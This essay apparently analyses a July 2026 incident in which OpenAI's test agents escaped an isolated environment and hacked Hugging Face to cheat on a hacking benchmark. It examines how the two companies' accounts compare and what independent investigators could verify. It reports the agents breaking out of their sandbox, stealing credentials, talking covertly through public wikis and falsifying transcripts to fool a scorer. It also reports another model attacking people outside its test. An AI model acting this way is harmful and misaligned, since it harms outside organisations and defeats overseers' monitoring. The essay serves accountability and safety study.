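GAO could dispute a developer's view of its safeguards because its investigators kept their own record of each test. Hugging Face got such a record by accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers in an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents left traces in both companies' systems and on public websites, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's account with evidence that OpenAI did not control.

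### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI had the first warnings. According to its technical report of 26 August, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Agents had set up the board on an internal server meant for downloading software. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test. On-call staff let the test continue. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

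The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected them and shut them out, then announced the attack on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated intrusions into its own infrastructure. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server addresses in its own investigation. Also on 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the attack without naming a developer. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

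| Event | Date | First disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start using unauthorised message boards | May | 5 August, by OpenAI |
| Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI server | 26 June | 5 August, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI staff look into an alert and let the test continue | 27 June | 26 August, by OpenAI |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 20 July | 21 July, by OpenAI |

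Hugging Face could see the break-in, and the public learned of it within days. The events that only OpenAI could see took between six weeks and three months to become public. Some of that delay is reasonable, because OpenAI had to reconstruct what thousands of agents had done. But its staff investigated the 27 June alert at the time, so OpenAI probably had a record of it from the start.

### How OpenAI's account changed

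In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI discovered with Hugging Face's help that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face discovered the break-in and had locked the agents out six days before the alert of 19 July. By OpenAI's description, that alert concerned activity that played no part in the break-in.

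The first statement also blamed two models, the public GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July OpenAI said the second was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also said the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

Later disclosures also put the start of the incident earlier. The July statement described one evaluation that went wrong. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI's researchers said that agents had broken into the company's own systems weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The 27 June alert became public only with the technical report, and Axios made it the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

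Most of these changes added facts embarrassing to OpenAI, which is a reason to trust the later versions more. But a reader who read only the July statement would have thought OpenAI had no warning.

### What Hugging Face established from its own evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, is the most independent account of the attack, because the company wrote it before it knew that OpenAI was involved. The company used more than 17,000 recorded events to work out that AI agents had run the whole attack, spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend, and reached some internal datasets and credentials.

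It could not identify the attacker, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Both guesses were wrong, since the agents came from a developer's own test.

Hugging Face published a much more detailed timeline on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. This version is less independent, because OpenAI contributed to it. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed the actions from logs the agent left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, so they don't come purely from Hugging Face's own servers. OpenAI did not control those logs, but they could easily omit actions that agents took by other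 routes.

The two companies' dates agree. Hugging Face wrote that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. OpenAI dates the first leak from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and Hugging Face's last recorded action is at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours later. The agreement is only moderate confirmation, because the companies had been sharing findings for a week when the timeline came out.

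OpenAI's technical report says that agents downloaded four private code repositories, which Hugging Face's first post doesn't mention. The post mentions only datasets and credentials. A victim has reasons to play down an attack, but the omission may be innocent, because Hugging Face was still assessing the damage when it wrote the post.

Hugging Face first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and was able to analyse the logs as quickly as it needed.

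### What METR and Redwood Research saw

Hugging Face's logs show what agents did to its servers, but not how many agents took part or why. OpenAI had that evidence and invited two researchers from METR, one of the teams in Anthropic's pilot, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

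These figures come from 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI supplied this data. The investigators could ask for more, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 99 of 100 messages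 to an agent in the set. If 5% of messages had come from missing agents, a result that good would occur only about 4% of the time.

The test is clever, other outside researchers could copy it, and OpenAI deserves credit for responding to an unflattering result. But OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for use of the board, and the investigators tested them with messages from the board, so both would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Matching Hugging Face's 17,600 actions to the transcripts would be a better test. Neither August report gives the result of such a match.

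The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a fake result, such as a command that appears to print one word but returns another. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

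OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this. In it, OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Both claims could be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators explain the discrepancy. It matters because investigators who rely on transcripts assume that the agents could not rewrite them.

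The investigators also disagree with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the right answers. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face's logs can't settle the disagreement because they would look the same under either motive, but the agents' written reasoning supports Wijk and colleagues.

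### The limits of their access

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their investigation. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. Hugging Face, by contrast, analysed its logs with a model that had no part in the attack.

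OpenAI also set the dates, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that some of their decisions about wording and redactions reflected a worry that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

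The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into either company's systems, or how OpenAI handled its own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for analysis of 7–13 July only. The formal period began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced its server. They therefore did not examine the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, which was probably the most important decision OpenAI's staff made.

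A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. That is a fair standard for an event this serious. Still, the investigators got much more than OpenAI first offered, and they used it to correct their early drafts.

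### What rests on OpenAI's word

Several important facts have no outside support, including OpenAI's account of the early warnings. That account is believable, because a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes. But OpenAI also writes that when it replaced the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. Responders had already linked the 27 June alert to that board. Both can be true if the on-call staff didn't pass the information on, but outsiders can't check who knew what.

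Outsiders also can't test the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI sensibly restricted access to it after the incident, and the investigators were never able to run it. Nor can outsiders verify OpenAI's claim that the incident had no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but it had brought in CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

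The weakest claims are about what would have happened under other conditions. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI did get an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its staff let the test go on. Under its new rule, staff should pause a test unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule seems more useful than the alert itself. An outsider could check the rule by setting off alerts without warning, much as GAO tested the chatbots.

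### Traces on public websites

The agents used public websites to store tools and stolen data, and some of this material survived. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, studied two public Hugging Face repositories. Hugging Face had also sent the repositories' files to VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, where subscribers can still get them. HiddenLayer received no data from the developer or Hugging Face, so this evidence depends least on their cooperation.

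Boyd Kane, an AI safety researcher with no particular background in security, had OpenAI's coding tool search the internet for other traces of the attack. Kane's *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* describes files from the attack in a public archive, which had gone offline by 9 August. One file contained the address of an OpenAI server. Someone could therefore have suspected OpenAI without any announcement, although the address is not proof, since an attacker could have planted it.

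But Kane recognised the files partly because their names matched those in Hugging Face's timeline. The files are therefore good evidence that the published accounts are accurate, but much weaker evidence that an outsider would have found the attack without help. They also show little of what happened inside either company.

Another group of researchers did find agent activity that OpenAI had not announced. Agents had used old public wikis as message boards from May, making about 13,000 edits in one week in June (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). A moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. The evidence was public for three months, but nobody recognised it until the Hugging Face attack prompted the researchers to look.

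Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wikis for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but that doesn't explain why the company had stayed silent. OpenAI's technical report, published nine days before the discovery, doesn't mention the wikis. The report was about Hugging Face, so the omission doesn't make it false, but readers could easily have assumed its history of the message boards was complete.

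### Incidents that nobody outside noticed

Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation that promotes independent verification, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield argue that the public knows of such incidents only because companies chose to disclose them. This is too strong for the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role. The argument fits Anthropic much better. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody had detected those intrusions at the time, and without the review they would probably have stayed unknown, so no incident database could have listed them.

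Sometimes an outside organisation runs the test and so holds the full record. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found and disclosed that, during its own evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) analyses unredacted transcripts, which the institute is also sharing with METR. Anthropic could not have kept the incident quiet, but the institute was investigating its own mistake as well as the model's.

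METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logging would help only if companies also searched their old records, because Anthropic had missed three break-ins that were already in its records.
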